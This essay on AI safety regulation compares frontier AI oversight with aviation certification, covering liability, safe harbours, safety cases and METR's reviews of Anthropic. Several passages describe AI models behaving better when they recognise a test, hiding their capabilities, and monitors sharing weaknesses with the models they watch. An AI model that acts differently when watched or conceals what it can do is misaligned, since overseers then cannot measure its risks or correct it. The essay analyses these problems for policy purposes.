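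Thousands of test runs can miss rare behaviour. A model that behaves well in all of 10,000 runs could still have a true failure rate of about three in 10,000, which would mean about 300 failures a day if people used it a million times a day.

Aircraft makers cannot directly test for failures that happen once in a billion flights, so they estimate their likelihood by combining the failure rates of separate systems. If three systems each fail once in 1,000 flights, and their failures are independent, all three will fail together about once in a billion flights. AI developers also use several safeguards, but a model and the program monitoring it may share a weakness, especially if the monitor is a similar model. Multiplying their failure rates would then make the combination look much safer than it is.

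The conditions of a test also affect its result. The UK institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and Anthropic had switched off safeguards that it uses in its general releases. The test therefore does not show how often a released model would do the same. The institute no longer gives models internet access in these tests, so later results may not be comparable. A model may also behave better if it recognises a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this among its limitations and says that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

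### A product that keeps changing

AI developers often replace their models within months, whereas airlines have flown versions of the 737 for more than half a century. METR published its review of Anthropic's July models on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date the review covered. If an equivalence finding took as long as the European review of the SR20, developers would replace their models several times before it was finished.

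The regulator would approve a testing method rather than a model, so its finding could apply to later models. But Anthropic also warns that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. A method that worked on earlier models could fail on a newer one, so the regulator would have to decide when to check it again.

### Who could check

Anyone with access to a released model can question it, but inspecting its internal workings requires its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, which developers usually keep secret. Outsiders would therefore find the new method harder to check than the tests it replaced.

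Outside evaluators have begun to get more access to AI companies. In November 2026 OpenAI announced, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that four organisations would examine its work from inside the company. One of them, Goodfire, specialises in the inner workings of models. The arrangement includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a single exercise, run earlier that year, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part, so an evaluator can ask competitors the same questions.

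But the companies still control much of what the public can see. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions prevent other scientists from judging whether METR interpreted the evidence correctly.

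Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared evaluators such as METR to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. The point about authority seems right. The FAA also relies on companies for data, and Boeing's pilots deceived it, but it can demand more evidence and refuse a certificate if the company doesn't provide it.

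### Why a developer might prefer not to look

Liability should make AI developers careful, but it can also discourage them from testing their models for dangers. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) explains that if someone is later hurt, the victim's lawyers can use a company's test results to show that the model could cause such harm and that the company knew it. Proof that the company knew can lead to punitive damages. The company can cite the same tests as evidence of care, but it may still decide that it is safer not to test.

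Makers of other dangerous products have the same incentive, but regulators can force many of them to run tests. AI developers have faced much less regulation. They also employ many of the leading experts and have the most advanced models, so society depends on them to discover the risks.

Liability can even make a riskier release more attractive. A developer that runs a model on its own computers may have logs showing that a criminal used the model. If the developer publishes the weights instead, anyone can run the model privately, and victims may struggle to prove which model the criminal used.

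#### Why Ramakrishnan still defends negligence

Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability, partly because AI may greatly benefit people who never pay the developer. Too much liability might then keep useful products off the market, as in Schwartzstein and Shleifer's model. Negligence also covers dangers that product liability law may not cover, such as a stolen model or one that escapes during a company's own research.

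He also argues that negligence works better than strict liability when a disaster would cost more than the developer owns. The developer would lose everything under strict liability however careful it was, but might avoid paying under negligence if it took care. In his example, a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause $200 billion of harm and chooses between three safety programmes. The table adds expected costs calculated from his figures.

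| Safety programme | Price | Chance of disaster | Expected cost to society | Developer's expected cost, strict liability | Developer's expected cost if courts excuse the advanced programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $2,010m | $60m | $60m |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $1,050m | $75m | $50m |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $400m | $205m | $200m |

Under strict liability the developer chooses the basic programme. Under negligence it chooses the advanced one, if courts consider that careful enough. On Ramakrishnan's own figures, negligence gives the developer too little incentive to choose the comprehensive programme, although he calls the incentive significant. The comprehensive programme costs $200 million, while the basic one costs $60 million including the risk of bankruptcy. If courts demanded the comprehensive programme, the developer would do best to choose the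 basic one.

A regulator could require the comprehensive programme, which costs society least. This supports Ramakrishnan's conclusion that liability alone is not enough. He wants the law to make developers investigate and reduce risks, and to give officials or independent experts the power to check this before anyone is hurt. He adds that a developer already facing a ruinous claim might take more risks in the hope of earning enough to survive.

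This is a stronger position than he took in 2024, when he wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that detailed rules might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. But he has long wanted liability to continue alongside regulation. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) urged legislators to be careful about letting compliance protect developers from lawsuits. Like Weil and Arnold, they saw an advantage in courts judging each case after an accident, but acknowledged that a lawsuit can take years or even decades.

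### A safe harbour for testing and disclosure

Legislators could try to protect developers who look for dangers. A law might, for example, stop plaintiffs from using a test result to claim punitive damages if the developer had promptly disclosed the result. The developer would still have to compensate people for their injuries.

Aviation has rules with a similar purpose. U.S. law bars the use of NTSB accident reports in lawsuits for damages. The FAA also generally waives penalties for pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential system run by NASA.

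A safe harbour of this kind could cover any testing method, so it would not favour standard ones. But it would answer only part of Ramakrishnan's argument. A bad result could still drive away customers or help a victim prove that the model caused an injury. Keeping the results out of court would remove the second risk but might deprive victims of their best evidence. The protection would also not help with losses larger than the developer's assets.

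A safe harbour could do harm if it let a developer disclose a serious danger, release the model anyway and avoid punitive damages. A careful law would protect the decision to test and disclose, but not the decision to release.

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislators could make a developer pay extra damages for a harm if it had failed to look for that harm or had not hired independent investigators. He thinks such changes are worth considering but unlikely to be enough. Compulsory testing deals with the problem more directly, because a developer can no longer avoid the evidence by choosing not to look.

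Under one of his suggested penalties, a developer would pay extra after a catastrophe if it had skipped a specific precaution that a comparable company used and that might have prevented the harm. This would encourage competitors to adopt the inspection method, but it would also make it risky for the method's inventor to drop any of the usual tests, so the inventor would probably keep running them all.

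### How well current methods establish safety

Anthropic argued in an August 2026 report that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what their developer intended. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of the company's safeguards and training.

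The reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. They worked only from the internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing.

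The argument that an AI model is safe because its capabilities are limited gets weaker with each more powerful model. An aircraft design, by contrast, usually becomes easier to defend over time, because every safe flight adds to its record.

METR had also criticised an earlier Anthropic report, from February 2026, which argued that the risk from automated research was very low. In the original version of its review, METR (2026) said that the report did not adequately support that conclusion.

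*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed safety cases as one way for developers to explain why their systems are safe enough. OpenAI has since turned to them, describing them as an aspiration in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026). The company said it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

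OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required one review before its staff could use a new model and another before release. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. These precautions are useful, and a safety case gives reviewers a written argument to challenge. But OpenAI, unlike Cirrus, does not need a regulator to accept its argument.

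Cotra (2026), who works with the evaluator METR but was giving her own views, does not think AI is ready for this approach. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, she argues that companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. Developers report their models' test scores, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on those tests. She wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can judge it for themselves.

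If she is right, a safe harbour tied to today's methods would protect developers who pass tests that may not detect the danger. Because their protection would depend on those tests, developers would also have a reason to defend them after someone had found better ones.

### Who should have to prove safety

The strongest argument against a fixed list of tests is that AI changes quickly. The FAA took more than two years to rule on updates to ASTM's standards for small aircraft, and a list of AI tests left unchanged for that long could miss dangers that arose after regulators wrote it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments adopt safeguards on which there is a consensus now and strengthen them as capabilities grow. This could work if someone updates the safeguards promptly, but the leading developers would probably influence the consensus and might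 prefer tests they already run.

Other features of AI are reasons to demand more proof. Many of the people a disaster might kill would never have used the model or agreed to the risk. The damage could exceed any developer's assets, and the evidence that current methods work is weak.

These are reasons to put the burden on every developer. The FAA was right to ask more of Cirrus than of a company with a conventional wing, because conventional aircraft had been flown for decades. The usual AI tests have no comparable record, so using them doesn't justify asking less of a developer than of one with a different method.

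If nobody can yet prove that a powerful model is safe, requiring proof amounts to banning it. Even a lower standard would delay useful products and might be hardest on small companies. A regulator could limit these effects by making the required proof depend on what a model can do. The developer of a weak model might only have to show that it can't cause a catastrophe, while the developer of a more capable one would have to show that its safeguards work. This depends on measuring capability reliably, which is difficult if a model can hide what it can do.

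In *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI* (2020), Will Hunt of the University of California, Berkeley, asked whether competition was leading aviation companies to adopt AI recklessly. He found little sign of this, and the industry was moving slowly. Hunt took this as evidence that competitors need not cut corners on safety, though critics of safety standards might see the slowness as a drawback. However, aviation already had a strong regulator, and the developers of the most advanced AI models are competing without one.
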